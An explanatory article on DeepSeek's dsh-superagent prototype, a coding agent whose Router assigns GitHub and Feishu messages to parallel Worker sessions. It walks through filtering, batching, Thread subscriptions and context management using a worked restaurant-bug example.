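# How DeepSeek's dsh-superagent turns GitHub issues and Feishu chats into coding work

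## What DeepSeek released and the terms needed to follow it

dsh-superagent is an experimental AI agent for software teams. Its maker is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that develops large language models. The program takes development requests from one code repository on GitHub and, if a team wants it, from group chats in the workplace app Feishu. It gives each request to a separate AI agent and returns the result to the conversation the request came from, for example as a proposed code change.

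DeepSeek released a design article and the prototype's code on the evening of Saturday, 31 October 2026. The article is in Chinese, about 16,000 characters long, and its title translates as "Exploring Super-agent design: towards more autonomous agent systems". The DeepSeek Harness team, which builds the company's agent tools, posted it on WeChat, and the financial portal East Money (东方财富网) reprinted the text the same night in *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* (2026). The team uploaded the code to GitHub in a single batch 24 minutes before the article went out, according to *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent*, a hands-on test by the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网).

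The code carries an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it. DeepSeek describes the release as a research prototype and "not an official DeepSeek product", according to Constantin's *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats* (2026). Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026) relays a warning from the project's GitHub page that the software is not production-ready. The team introduces its article as a discussion of architecture for engineers, not a description of features in DeepSeek's existing software. Leiphone complained that many news reports still treated the release as a product launch.

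### One small bug, on GitHub and in a chat

For their test, Leiphone's reporters wrote a small restaurant ordering program and planted several bugs in it. One bug causes a tiny decimal error in order totals. Such bugs are common because computers store many decimal fractions only approximately. In most programming languages, for example, 0.1 plus 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. The fix is short, but it goes through every stage that matters for dsh-superagent.

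The program's code is in a repository, a shared project folder on GitHub with a full history of changes. A colleague who notices a strange total opens an issue, a numbered page with a title, a description and space for comments. To get a particular person's attention, the colleague types @ followed by that person's account name. This is called a mention, and GitHub notifies the account. An AI agent can also have a GitHub account, so people can mention it in the same way.

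Whoever takes the job edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a page that shows the changed lines so the team can decide whether to accept them. Colleagues read the change and comment on it. Meanwhile, a service runs the project's automated tests on the new code, which is called continuous integration, or CI. One test might check that the code adds two prices correctly. If the tests pass and the reviewers are satisfied, somebody merges the change into the main code.

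Much of the discussion about a bug never reaches GitHub, though. Feishu is a workplace chat app from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A colleague may write in a Feishu group that the totals look wrong again, without opening an issue or mentioning anyone. By the time somebody merges the fix, information about one rounding error may be spread across a chat, an issue, a pull request and a page of test results.

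### How an agent works on it

A language model by itself only produces text. To fix a bug, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The tools let it open and edit files and run commands.

The work happens in a session, one continuous conversation between the model and its tools. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness sends it the record of the session each time. That record has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. This becomes a problem in long sessions, where old test output and half-relevant files accumulate, along with details of any other bugs handled in the same session.

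Within a session, most agents run what engineers call a ReAct loop, a name made from "reason" and "act". For the rounding bug it might go like this:

1. The model reads the issue and reasons that the error probably sits where the program adds up prices.
2. It calls a tool to open that file, and the harness returns the contents.
3. It calls another tool to change the calculation, then a third to run the tests.
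4. It reads the test results. If a test fails it goes round again, and otherwise it reports that the fix is ready.

In the usual version of the loop, the model waits for each tool to finish and may not respond to anything new in the meantime, as explained in 爱范儿's *DeepSeek 重磅发布全新 Agent 架构* (2026), a report from the evening of the release. If the tests take ten minutes and the developer sends a message after one minute asking for the program to store prices in whole cents instead, the message goes unanswered for the other nine.

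An agent can also start a subagent to do part of its job. The subagent works under the agent that started it, in a second session with its own context. For example, it might find every place where the program adds prices and return only the list, which keeps the search itself out of the main session.

The "super" in "Super-agent" means "above", as Cui Tianyi, head of DeepSeek's product department, explained on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, according to Leiphone. It refers to a layer that coordinates the agents doing the work, not to superhuman ability. A permanent session, called the Router, assigns tasks to separate sessions, called Workers.

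### DeepSeek Harness

According to *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* (2026), DeepSeek released the first version of its harness, DeepSeek Harness (dsh), with its source code on 13 August 2026, after OpenAI had released Codex and Anthropic had released Claude Code.

Harness consists of a small core, the Cordis kernel, and plugins. The kernel loads and unloads the plugins and manages the dependencies between them. According to DeepSeek's product page, everything outside the kernel is a plugin, including the models, tools, sessions, storage, working loop and user interface. A developer can swap or add plugins without changing Harness's source code.

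dsh-superagent is such an addition. It runs as a bundle for DeepSeek Harness, in the words of TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026), which means that it is a package of plugins and that a team has to install Harness to use it.

DeepSeek reported that Harness had 1.54 million daily users and about 35,000 plugins from outside developers as of 4 November, according to Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*. These figures cover Harness as a whole, so they don't measure how many teams have tried the prototype.

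### The limit the team wants to remove

A developer can easily manage one agent working on one bug. With six bugs, the developer opens six sessions, which don't share information. If the agent fixing order totals decides that prices are whole cents, the agent fixing printed receipts won't take that into account until the developer tells it. The commentary outlet Zimubang (字母榜) writes in *详解Super Agent* (2026) that only the user knows the whole picture.

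The Harness team observes that one person can usually follow only three to five active sessions at a time. It concludes that the model's ability limits what an agent can do on a single task, while human attention limits how many tasks can run at once.

The figure of three to five active sessions is only the team's own observation. The team cites no study and doesn't say how many people it watched or what counted as an active session. The range sounds plausible for agents that come back with a question every few minutes, but rather low for agents that work undisturbed for an afternoon. The team also writes that agents need less and less step-by-step supervision, so the figure may rise without any new architecture. The argument holds as long as the limit is low enough to leave useful work undone, and a developer who switches between windows all day will probably agree that it is.

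The team finds that connecting an ordinary agent to its chat lets messages reach the agent but leaves other problems. Messages still queue behind whatever the agent's one session is doing, details from different tasks still mix, and everything stops when somebody closes the laptop the agent runs on. In the design article, the team traces this to the interface that programs use to reach language models, which is built around separate conversations. Products have kept that structure, so users have to manage sessions by hand. The team wants the system to manage sessions and the user to see only tasks.

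Running several sessions uses more tokens, the units of text by which providers measure and bill a model's work. According to Zimubang, DeepSeek acknowledges the extra use. Zimubang's author sums up the design as spending tokens to save people's time and attention.

### Four properties

The team wants a Super-agent to be continuous, efficient, proactive and persistent.

The team uses "continuous" to mean that users deal with what feels like a single agent, wherever they write. In the team's example, someone proposes plan A in a chat and later switches to plan B in a comment on the pull request, and the agent changes course. Users shouldn't have to keep track of which session has which plan. For the rounding bug, plan A might be to round every total to two decimals and plan B to store prices in whole cents.

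An efficient agent answers quickly and works on several tasks in parallel. While the tests for the rounding fix are still running, the developer can report that receipts show the wrong time, and the agent starts working on that too.

Being proactive means the agent acts on a complaint in the group chat even when the message mentions nobody. It tries to reproduce the fault in the background and replies only if it has something worth showing. Zimubang compares this with Claude Duet, a preview product from Anthropic that reads a user's mail and calendar unprompted and prepares a morning briefing.

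Persistence means staying online and recovering from faults. 爱范儿 gives the example of a computer that loses its network connection in the middle of a job. Once the computer reconnects, the job should resume without anyone explaining the bug again.

The team argues that a single ReAct loop cannot deliver all four at once. In the rounding bug example, they conflict because one long session keeps both plans in context but does one thing at a time, while a new session for every message is fast but has no record of plan A.

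### The article, the internal instance and the public code

The name Super-agent refers to three things, which press reports have tended to treat as one. The design article describes the most complete version, including parts that exist only as proposals. DeepSeek also runs an internal instance for its developers, built on DeepSeek Harness. The team says this instance reproduces and fixes bugs, responds to code reviews and helps develop Harness. The third is the public code, dsh-superagent. Constantin reports that DeepSeek, in its introductory notes, describes this code as different from the internal version and missing some of the article's ideas.

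DeepSeek's internal instance and its public code are easy to confuse. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim To Rival Anthropic* (2026), the best-known description of the release, presented it as a challenge to Claude Code, Anthropic's popular coding agent, and said that the open-source offering can watch developers' group chats and suggest solutions "without being summoned". Leiphone objects that this describes the internal instance. By default, the public code only records that it would have taken up such a message. The objection is fair for the default settings, but *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a team can switch the prototype to an automatic mode after reviewing those records. The public code may therefore do what Bloomberg described once a team has set it up that way, but DeepSeek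 has shown this only on its own instance.

The evidence on how well any of this works is of several kinds:

- The design argument in the article. Readers can check its reasoning, but it contains proposals as well as working parts.
- DeepSeek's reports from its own use, with screenshots. They concern the internal instance, which outsiders cannot inspect.
- The public code and its documentation, which anyone can read and run.
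- An experiment in the article, in which DeepSeek measured how the Router copes with a simulated stream of messages.
- Leiphone's test of the public code on its ordering program. It dates from the first two weeks after the release: 网易's *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent* (2026), the copy on the portal NetEase, went up on 11 November, although Leiphone's own page bears the date 1 December.

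## The design article: one Router that assigns work and many Workers that do it

The technical part of the design article begins with a choice about sessions. An agent that receives messages all day can put them all into one session or open a new session for each. The team describes this as a trade-off between continuity (how much of the overall picture the agent keeps) and throughput (how much work it finishes in a given time).

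For example, three messages might arrive about the restaurant program. The first is a report that order totals are slightly off, the second is a report that receipts show the wrong time, and the third is a request that the program store prices in whole cents.

With a single session, the model has all three messages in its context, so it can see that the third changes how it should fix the first. But it doesn't start on the receipt bug until it has tested the fix for the totals, and the team writes that mixing the details of several tasks also makes the results worse.

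With a new session for each message, all three jobs start at once. The session working on the totals has no information about whole cents and may round to two decimals, while another session rewrites how the program stores prices. Both may then post contradictory answers in the chat. The team acknowledges that this only matters when tasks are related. For unrelated bugs, a separate session for each would be enough.

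The team's solution gives the two jobs to different layers. A permanent Router keeps track of the overall work and talks to people, while many Workers carry out tasks at the same time. The layers divide responsibilities, so either can contain several sessions, and parts of the Router can be ordinary code that doesn't call a language model.

In existing products, a session holds the model's context, but people also use it to organise projects, with one window for each piece of work. If the system manages sessions itself, designers have to decide what users should see instead. The team treats that as a separate product question.

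### What the Router does

For the rounding bug, the Router's part would go roughly like this:

1. A colleague writes in the group chat that the totals look wrong, and the message reaches the Router.
2. The Router compares it with what it knows about current tasks, to find out whether a Worker already has this bug.
3. If none does, the Router creates a Worker and gives it the task. It is then free for the next message, perhaps the one about receipts.
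4. The Worker reports that a fix is ready. The Router tells the colleague and keeps the main result in its memory.

Later comments on the same bug can go straight to the Worker through a subscription, but the Router still writes the replies.

The team calls the Router a "sequence point", a programming term for a point where everything before it has taken effect and nothing after it has. Messages from chat, GitHub and email all go through the Router, which puts them in one order. If somebody proposes rounding in the chat at ten and whole cents on the pull request at eleven, the system has to determine which proposal came last.

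The Router also remembers information that spans tasks. Its context window can't hold every task's full history, so it looks up older tasks by identifier when someone mentions them again, according to 李's (2026) *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构*, a detailed summary by the technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西).

The Router does no development work itself. If it ran tests, the design would be back to a single busy session. The team suggests that the Router may not even need Bash, the command line through which agents usually run programs. Leiphone found that the public code gives the Router Bash anyway, but its reporters didn't consider that much of a problem.

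### A light model for the Router, a strong one for Workers

The team reports that the Router's work is often simpler than it looks, and that a lighter model usually does it quickly and well enough. A typical decision is short, such as whether a message belongs to an existing task or needs a new Worker. Speed matters more for the Router than for a Worker because a slow Router delays every new request.

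A Worker has to understand the code, find the fault and write a change that passes review. Its model determines the quality of the result, so the team recommends the strongest one available. Leiphone's setup followed this division, using DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash for the Router and V4-Pro for the Workers.

The argument for a light Router is based on the team's experience, and the passage includes no comparison between Routers running on different models. The argument is convincing for ordinary cases, since matching "the totals are still wrong" to an open task about totals doesn't take much intelligence. Noticing that whole-cent prices will also change the receipts is harder, because the Router has to understand something about both tasks, and the design relies on it to make such connections.

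A Router's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Tests and a reviewer check a Worker's code, but if the Router wrongly ignores a message, there is no pull request to review. Leiphone's reporters share this worry, and compare the user to a Chinese emperor who listened to one favoured official and didn't learn that the country was in chaos.

### Why one Router doesn't become a bottleneck as quickly as it seems

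The team used a single permanent session for its Router and sent everything through it. They found that it backed up less easily than one would expect, because events are batched. New events accumulate while the model is working on one call, and the next call handles all of them together.

As soon as the Router is free, it takes the messages that are waiting and handles them in one call, without waiting for a batch to fill up. When few messages are coming in, each gets its own call and a fast answer. The batches grow when messages arrive in a burst of, say, twenty.

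This saves time because a language model processes input much faster than it generates the same amount of output. It handles many input tokens in parallel, in a stage called prefill, but generates output one token at a time. Router calls have long inputs and short outputs, so an extra message adds some fast prefill and perhaps one more line of output.

Let t(n) be the time of a call that handles n events. The time per event is then t(n)/n, and it falls as long as t(n) grows more slowly than n. A simple approximation is

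t(n) = a + bn

where a is the time that every call needs regardless of the number of events, for instance to read the Router's instructions and existing context, and b is the additional time for each event. Dividing by n gives

t(n)/n = a/n + b

The fixed part gets spread over more events, so the time per event falls towards b but never below it. With invented values of 5 seconds for a and 1 second for b, the figures are:

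| Events in one call (n) | Time for the call, t(n) | Time per event, t(n)/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 s | 6 s |
| 2 | 7 s | 3.5 s |
| 5 | 10 s | 2 s |
| 10 | 15 s | 1.5 s |
| 20 | 25 s | 1.25 s |

DeepSeek's own experiment showed a fall from 6.4 to 1.6 seconds per decision, as 李 reports.

Batching helps a queue more than it may appear from the table. If an event arrives every 3 seconds and the Router takes 6 seconds to handle each one separately, it has handled only ten of twenty events after a minute, and the backlog keeps growing. With batching, each call eventually takes about 7.5 seconds and handles two or three events, so the Router keeps up. In this example, it could keep up until events arrived at nearly one per second. Beyond that rate, each call would last long enough for an even bigger batch to collect, and no batch size would be enough.

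A person whose message is in a batch of ten waits 15 seconds for the call to finish, compared with 6 seconds for a call that handles only their message. But if each of the ten messages had its own call, one after another, the last person would wait a full minute.

The team gives two limits on n. All the events have to fit into the context window, and the model has to handle each of them correctly in a single turn. The Router will probably reach the second limit first, since chat messages are short and a context window can hold many of them. If the Router reads twenty messages and acts on only nineteen, it has missed a request, even if its time per event is low. The team doesn't give a number for either limit in its explanation of batching.

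The team considers one Router session enough for its current size, along with subscriptions and the ability to look up old tasks. It doesn't give a headcount with this assessment, so another company can't easily tell whether it needs more than one Router.

### How Workers stay apart, and how they notice conflicts

Each Worker has one task, its own context and a full set of tools. The Worker on the rounding bug doesn't see the files that another Worker opened for the receipts, and its reasoning and tool calls don't appear in the chat. Workers report to the Router, and only the Router answers people, which prevents the contradictory replies that separate sessions would produce.

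A Worker can start subagents if the task is large, or it can itself be a team of agents. The Router doesn't need these details to assign the task and receive a report.

The same arrangement can work behind an ordinary chat page. In the team's example of a personal assistant, the user sees one conversation covering several subjects, while the system gives each subject to a separate Worker that researches it and drafts a reply.

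Workers normally don't write to each other. The team expects most conflicts between them to show up in a shared place, such as a pull request that two Workers are changing. The comments and test results on that pull request form a Thread. If both Workers subscribe to it, they receive every new event and have a chance to notice the conflict and resolve it. The Router passes messages between them in the few remaining cases.

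This works best when the conflict has its own page on GitHub. The Workers for order totals and receipts would probably open separate pull requests. One changes prices to whole cents, so 12.50 becomes 1250, and the other still expects decimals. Neither Worker gets an event about the conflict unless they subscribe to each other's Threads, and each change may pass its own tests. The receipts may then go wrong only after somebody merges both.

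The Router could prevent that if the first Worker includes the new price format in its report and the Router connects that change to receipts, which print prices. In an ordinary setup, the developer has to carry this information between sessions. The Super-agent design gives that job to the Router, and whether this saves the developer any attention depends on how reliably the Router does it. A Worker's report therefore has to be short enough to keep the Router's context clean but include decisions that affect other tasks.

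### The difference from an agent team

Systems in which a central agent hands out work to other agents are common, and are usually called "agent teams". MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, describes how its version would handle a request for a long article. The user sends one message, and the system decides whether to split the job, which roles can work in parallel, which results need checking and what to remember for next time. MiniMax's main reason for using several agents is that a single agent would be judging its own work.

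The parts of such a job depend heavily on each other. A writer needs the researcher's facts, and a fact-checker may send the text back to the writer. The lead agent therefore has to understand the job in detail, plan the steps and keep coordinating them, which takes a lot of reasoning.

The Router assigns a stream of separate tasks to Workers without splitting up any task. It tracks that one Worker has the totals and another has the receipts, but it doesn't plan how either of them edits the code, so it can run on a lighter model than the lead of an agent team. A Super-agent would give MiniMax's article to one Worker, which could run the entire agent team internally.

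*详解Super Agent*, a commentary by Zimu AI (字母AI), argues that this design is completely different from a main agent with subagents, because the Router only decides who gets a task while a lead agent has to coordinate every step. Zimu AI expects readers to object that the two are the same. It also mentions an Anthropic article from a few days earlier which, in Zimu AI's summary, argued that many subagents are less efficient than a single agent.

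That is a fair answer to the point about efficiency, because coordination takes much more work when agents share one job than when their jobs have little to do with each other. But "completely different" goes too far, and the DeepSeek team doesn't claim it. The team writes that an ordinary agent team would count as the same two-layer architecture if its instructions told the main session to talk to the outside world and give each member a separate task, without doing any of the work itself. So a developer could get the basic structure by changing a prompt.

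Critics say DeepSeek has rearranged known multi-agent techniques, and they are largely right. Developers had used routers and subagents before, and batching is much older than language models. Databases, for example, save time by writing several transactions to disk together. Some of the press, including 爱范儿 in its headline, nevertheless presented the architecture as "brand-new" (全新).

The team closes its article by saying that it offers no new theory and has applied classic ideas from computer systems to agents, including task scheduling and event-driven design, as 钱, 张 and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek发布最新Agent架构 让AI指挥AI*, a news report on the site Zhejiang Online (浙江在线). The team also argues that similar constraints lead to similar architectures, so it expects personal assistants and coding agents to end up with much the same structure. If that is right, we should expect some resemblance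 to other systems, but it would still take measurements to show how well this particular combination works.

### Splitting the Router, and running several Super-agents

The team does not settle what to do when one Router is no longer enough. It suggests adding several layers of filtering, or sharding the Router, which means splitting it into sessions that each take a share of the events. More shards can handle more events, but each has a smaller part of the memory.

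Suppose one Router session handles the chat and another handles GitHub. A colleague proposes rounding in the chat and then asks for whole cents on the pull request. The GitHub session receives the second message without the first, and users again have to think about which session has which information. Splitting by project would avoid this problem, but a change to prices that affects two projects would bring it back. Filtering keeps the memory in one place but helps only if many of the messages are noise. When there are too many real requests, the original trade-off between continuity and throughput returns inside the Router layer. The team expects it to remain until somebody solves the problem of global memory, meaning a memory that all the sessions can share.

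The team also asks, in Leiphone's paraphrase, where the boundaries should lie between the contexts of several complete Super-agents, each with its own Router and Workers. Leiphone couldn't test this setup or a split Router, because the public code has only one Router and one instance.

A restaurant chain might have one Super-agent for the developers of the ordering program and another for the developers of the accounting software. The accounting developers need to know about the switch to whole cents, but probably not every message in the other team's chat. If the two Super-agents share everything, both Routers have to follow twice as much, and private conversations may reach the wrong people. But without any sharing, an employee has to remember to tell the accounting team that 1250 now means 12.50.

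## The design article: how a message becomes a task

One Router session can serve a whole team only if most messages don't need a decision from it. The Harness team therefore puts lightweight checks in front of the Router and lets later messages about a task bypass it.

A Super-agent gets most of its input from events in the places where people work, not from prompts typed into a session. The design article calls these events Triggers and lists group messages, emails, calendar reminders, review comments and test results.

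Triggers are semi-structured. A chat message, for example, has fixed fields, such as the sender, group and time, as well as free-form text. A simple program can check the fields almost instantly and for almost nothing, but interpreting the text takes a language model, which is much slower and more expensive.

### One bug report, from arrival to assignment

This example, including its identifiers, is made up and uses the restaurant program again. Staff and developers share a Feishu group called "Ordering app". At 10:02, a waiter writes that table 6 had three starters at 10.10 each and the bill came to 30.299999999999997. Below that, the waiter pastes a long log from the till. The message doesn't mention the agent.

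1. The message arrives as a Trigger, and the system gives it the identifier M-481.
2. A program checks that it comes from Feishu, from a group on the team's list and from a member of staff. It passes the message on as a candidate.
3. A model reads the candidate along with the team's written policy, which includes the sentence "Treat reports of faults in the ordering program as tasks." It accepts the message.
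4. The Router finds no open task about totals, so it creates a Worker, W-17, and assigns it the bug.
5. W-17 subscribes to the chat topic that the message belongs to, a Thread with the identifier T-62. Further replies in that topic will go straight to W-17.

DeepSeek reports that its internal instance acts on messages that aren't addressed to it, like this one. Zimu AI notes that the public prototype starts work only when somebody asks or a written rule allows it.

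### Filtering: fixed rules first, then a model

Most messages in a busy group, such as shift discussions, thanks and lunch photos, have nothing to do with the agent. The team borrows the idea of a fast path and a slow path from computer systems, handling common, simple cases with a method that uses few resources and keeping a more demanding method for the rest.

On the fast path, ordinary code applies fixed rules about the source, the group and the sender. According to 李, a team can set the system to respond only to explicit requests from a given source, treat its messages as candidates, or ignore it completely. The restaurant's developers might choose "candidate" for the "Ordering app" group, "explicit requests only" for the managers' group and "ignore" for the bot that posts the weather.

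Candidate messages then go to the slow path, where a model uses the surrounding context and a policy written in plain language to decide whether each one calls for action. A developer can stop the agent from reacting to complaints about the menu by adding a sentence to the policy, without writing code.

Suppose the company's chats produce 1,000 messages a day, and ten of them report real faults. If a model needs 2,000 tokens of policy and context to judge one message, judging all 1,000 takes 2 million tokens. If the fixed rules remove 900 messages first, the model needs only 200,000. The rules save fewer tokens when messages arrive in bursts, because the model can judge a batch with a single copy of the policy.

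The rules also prevent false alarms. If the model mistakes 5% of irrelevant messages for tasks, the 990 irrelevant messages in this example produce about 50 unnecessary tasks a day. If the rules first remove 900 of those messages, the remaining 90 produce only four or five. The real difference is probably smaller, since fixed rules mostly remove easy cases, such as weather reports, that a model would rarely get wrong. It still matters, because every false alarm can start a Worker on the most expensive model.

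The fixed rules can also be wrong, and they produce the same error every time. If the waiter is new and nobody has added the account to the staff list, the code drops the report about table 6, and the waiter's next one, before any model reads them. But a developer can find the cause by reading the rules.

The model's mistakes are less regular. A waiter who writes "great, another free soup" may be reporting that the program left an item off the bill, or just saying that they got free soup. The model can interpret the same message correctly one time and incorrectly the next, depending on the messages around it. Changing the policy has similar risks. An instruction to ignore complaints about the menu may also make the model ignore a report that the menu page shows the wrong prices.

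The team suggests moving a decision into code once it is frequent, clear and stable. For example, if the model rejects the weather bot's messages every morning, someone should write a rule that rejects them. This makes the system cheaper to run over time, but a rule may outlast the reason for it. A bot that used to post only routine messages may start to report failed card payments, and a rule that rejects its messages will hide those too.

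Using a separate small model to filter messages would keep irrelevant ones away from the Router, but that model wouldn't have the Router's overview of current tasks. For example, "Still happening" is useful if a Worker is fixing the totals, but almost meaningless otherwise. A team using a separate model would therefore have to give it at least a list of open tasks.

### Routing: later messages go straight to the Worker

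The team calls a series of connected events a Thread. All events on one pull request form a Thread, and so do the messages in one chat topic or email exchange.

Once the Router has created a Worker for the first event in a Thread, ordinary code delivers later events to that Worker. When a colleague replies in T-62 that the error appears only with card payments, W-17 gets the reply without the Router deciding anything. If W-17 opens a pull request, it can also subscribe to the pull request's Thread, which we'll call T-70. Comments and status changes on the pull request then reach the Worker directly too, as 爱范儿 describes. If a test fails, W-17 receives the result and can start on a fix.

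Zimu AI compares this to calling the repairer who has already taken the job, instead of relaying every message through customer service.

Filtering comes before routing, so the rules can still drop a bot's automatic comment. The Router can also observe events in Threads that have a subscriber. This lets it keep an overview, but it only has to judge and assign events that no Worker has subscribed to.

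If each of five bugs produces one initial message and 19 later events, a Router that handles everything makes 100 decisions, but only five if the later events are delivered directly. Real workloads are less regular. According to 李, removing subscriptions in DeepSeek's experiment increased the number of Router decisions by about 30%.

Direct delivery depends on people replying in the right topic. If the colleague posts "card payments only" as a new message in the group, the message isn't part of T-62. It goes through the filter to the Router, which has to match it to W-17. Many people are careless about chat topics, so the Router will probably have to do this often. Once it has made the match, W-17 can subscribe to the new Thread as well.

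### Several Workers on one Thread

A Worker can subscribe to several Threads, and several Workers can subscribe to the same Thread. W-17 can subscribe to both the chat topic and the pull request. Another Worker, W-18, which is fixing the wrong time on receipts, can subscribe to T-70 as well as its own pull request.

If a reviewer then comments on T-70 asking for whole-cent prices, code delivers the comment to both Workers, and W-18 can change how it prints prices.

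But W-18 has to subscribe to T-70 before the comment arrives. A new Worker starts subscribed to the Thread its task came from, so a model first has to infer that changes to order totals might affect receipts.

Subscribing every Worker to everything would avoid missed connections but crowd their contexts again. If ten Workers each have one pull request with 20 events, subscribing every Worker to all ten pull requests produces 10 × 10 × 20 = 2,000 deliveries, compared with 200 if each Worker subscribes only to its own. The extra messages would also go to the strongest and most expensive models.

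### When a message doesn't belong to the task

People don't always stick to the subject. While W-17 is working on a rounding error, somebody may write in T-62 that the kitchen printer now prints every order twice. Code delivers this message to W-17 because it subscribes to T-62.

When an event is outside its task, a Worker can hand it back to the Router for a new assignment. The Router might then create a third Worker for the printer. A Worker can also unsubscribe from the topic, which makes sense if the whole conversation has moved on. New messages in the topic then go to the Router again.

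This design can easily miss a new request in an old Thread. W-17 may treat the printer as irrelevant and drop the report, although its task was only to ignore the printer itself. The Router can observe the Thread and may notice the message, but it isn't responsible for judging events that already have a subscriber. The waiter may then think the agent has accepted the report when no Worker is dealing with it.

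A Worker that hands back too much causes less harm, because the Router spends only a few seconds on a message and may return it to the same Worker. A cautious team would probably accept some extra work for the Router and instruct its Workers to hand back anything doubtful.

### Inline and Spill: how much the model gets to read

Once an event has a destination, the system has to decide how much information to send with it. Too much text distracts the model and wastes space in its context window, which the team equates with wasting the model's intelligence. With too little, the model has to call tools to fetch the rest, and each call adds a step.

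The design article proposes treating the model's context window like a cache, a small, fast store for data that a program will probably need soon. Information the model will probably need soon goes directly into the window ("inline"). Longer or rarely used information stays outside ("spill"), with a summary or reference in the window so that the model can fetch it.

Both names come from computing. A compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, may inline a short function by copying it to where the program uses it. The program then doesn't have to jump to another part of the code. When a processor runs out of registers, its few fastest storage places, the program spills some values into ordinary memory and loads them again later.

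To choose what to inline, the team relies on locality, the tendency of programs to need data close to what they have just used. In a chat, the messages just before and after a complaint are more likely to explain it than messages from last week. The team recommends starting with very little and adding nearby information step by step. For the waiter's message, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the model receives about M-481 |
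| --- | --- |
| Identifier and summary | M-481: wrong order total at table 6, log attached |
| Related identifiers added | The same, plus the chat topic T-62 and the neighbouring messages M-480 and M-482 |
| Neighbouring messages added | The same, plus the start of M-480, which asks whether anyone updated the app this morning, and of M-482, which reports that cash payments were fine |
| Long text cut off | The first 200 characters of the waiter's message, a note that 3,800 remain, and a tool call for reading on |

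The question about an update could save the Worker a lot of time, because if somebody did change the program that morning, the fault is probably in that change. With only the summary, the model might search the whole program first. The message about cash suggests that the fault is in the card payment code. The two additions together take up only a few dozen tokens.

The team gives the first 50 characters of a message as an example of how much to include. In Chinese, that holds about as much as 30 English words, which is often a complete chat message. For code review, the team suggests adding neighbouring comments from the same discussion.

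A small calculation shows why short texts are usually worth including. Let s be the length of a text in tokens, p the probability that the model will need it, and c the additional cost of a tool call, also in tokens. Including the text always costs s. Leaving it out costs p(s + c) on average, because the model fetches the text only when it needs it. Including it is cheaper if

s < p(s + c), or p > s/(s + c)

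Suppose a tool call uses the equivalent of 2,000 tokens on top of the text it fetches. A neighbouring message of 100 tokens is then worth including if the model will need it more than about 5% of the time. For a log of 3,000 tokens, the threshold is 60%. These figures leave out the delay caused by another call, which favours including more, and the effect of irrelevant text on the model's attention, which favours including less. The model also processes the included text again every time it reads the session, so a permanent Router should be stricter about what to include than a Worker that will finish in an hour.

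Cutting off long text can hide the important part. For example, the log might show near the end that the error started when the customer used a discount code. The model can choose to read the rest, but the first 200 characters may give it no reason to. A good summary would help, and a model could write one, but that would require another call.

### Chained recall: finding an old task again

Direct delivery keeps the Router free but leaves it with less detail about each task. If a colleague asks about a task from weeks ago, the Router has to look it up.

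The team gives every Trigger, Thread and Worker session a unique identifier, and includes the identifiers of closely related objects whenever the model receives one of them. When the model looks up an identifier, the result contains more identifiers with short summaries. The model can follow these one at a time, as a reader follows links on Wikipedia. The team calls this chained recall.

Suppose W-17 finished work on the rounding bug three weeks ago and has unsubscribed from its Threads. An accountant now asks in the old chat topic, "Did we end up rounding these or storing cents?" Because the topic has no subscriber, the question goes to the Router.

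1. The new message, M-902, comes with the identifier of its Thread, T-62. The Router looks up T-62 and gets a summary of the conversation about table 6, along with the identifier of W-17.
2. It looks up W-17. The result contains a short description of the finished task and a link to T-70, the review of the pull request.
3. It looks up T-70 and finds the beginning of a comment in which the reviewer asks for whole cents. It can read the full comment and the replies to check that W-17 made the change.
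4. The Router answers the accountant.

The accountant asked in a Feishu chat and the answer was in a GitHub review, but nobody had to remember where the developers had made the decision. The Router reads 1,500 tokens across the three lookups, 500 for each. W-17's full history, including test output and opened files, could easily run to 100,000.

If each object links to five others, the model can reach any one of up to 125 objects (5 × 5 × 5) in three steps while opening only three. But if it chooses the right link nine times out of ten, it gets all three right about 73% of the time. After a wrong choice it can go back and try another link, though this takes more calls.

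Finding the start of the chain is a bigger difficulty. The accountant asked in the old topic, so the message was already linked to the right Thread. If the accountant had asked "What did we decide about prices?" in a new group, the new Thread would have had no link to W-17. The Router would need a note about the task in its own memory, or some way to search for it. 李 reports only that chained recall reduces the Router's loss of earlier information.

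The identifiers also can't replace links that nobody created. If the developers discussed whole cents by phone and wrote only "done as agreed" on the pull request, the chain leads to the pull request but not to the reason for the decision.

### Which steps need a model's judgment

Ordinary code and language models take turns in this process:

| Step | What carries it out |
| --- | --- |
| Check the source, group and sender | Ordinary code |
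| Decide whether a candidate calls for action | A model, using the written policy |
| Match an event to a task or create a Worker | The Router's model |
| Deliver later events in a subscribed Thread | Ordinary code |
| Decide whether an event belongs to the task | The Worker's model |
| Attach identifiers and nearby text, and cut off long text | Ordinary code |
| Decide whether to read on or follow a link | The model that received the event |

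The code can prolong a model's mistake. Suppose the Router wrongly classifies the waiter's complaint as a receipt problem and assigns it to W-18. If W-18 subscribes to T-62, the code will send every further reply to the wrong Worker. The Router is not required to reassess those replies, so the mistake lasts until W-18 hands the task back or a person notices.

A team can check the code with ordinary tests, such as sending a message from an unlisted group and confirming that the system drops it. To check the model's decisions, the team needs a set of real messages labeled with the correct decisions, and it has to rerun them whenever somebody edits the policy or changes the model. The set should include messages that the fixed rules dropped, so that the team can count the real requests that never reached the model.

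## The design article: long tasks, disconnections and progress checks

Once Worker W-17 takes on the rounding bug, it spends much of its time running commands. A full set of tests may take ten minutes, and someone may close the laptop that holds the code before the job finishes. The design article's next three parts deal with slow tools, machines that go offline, and agents that keep working without making progress.

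### Why an ordinary loop can't take a message while it waits

A language model doesn't run while a tool runs. The harness calls the model, and the call ends once the model has requested a tool. The harness then runs the tool, adds the result to the session and calls the model again. During a ten-minute test run, therefore, the model can't read new messages, and the agent is stuck, as 网易科技's *人类注意力不够用了？* (2026) puts it.

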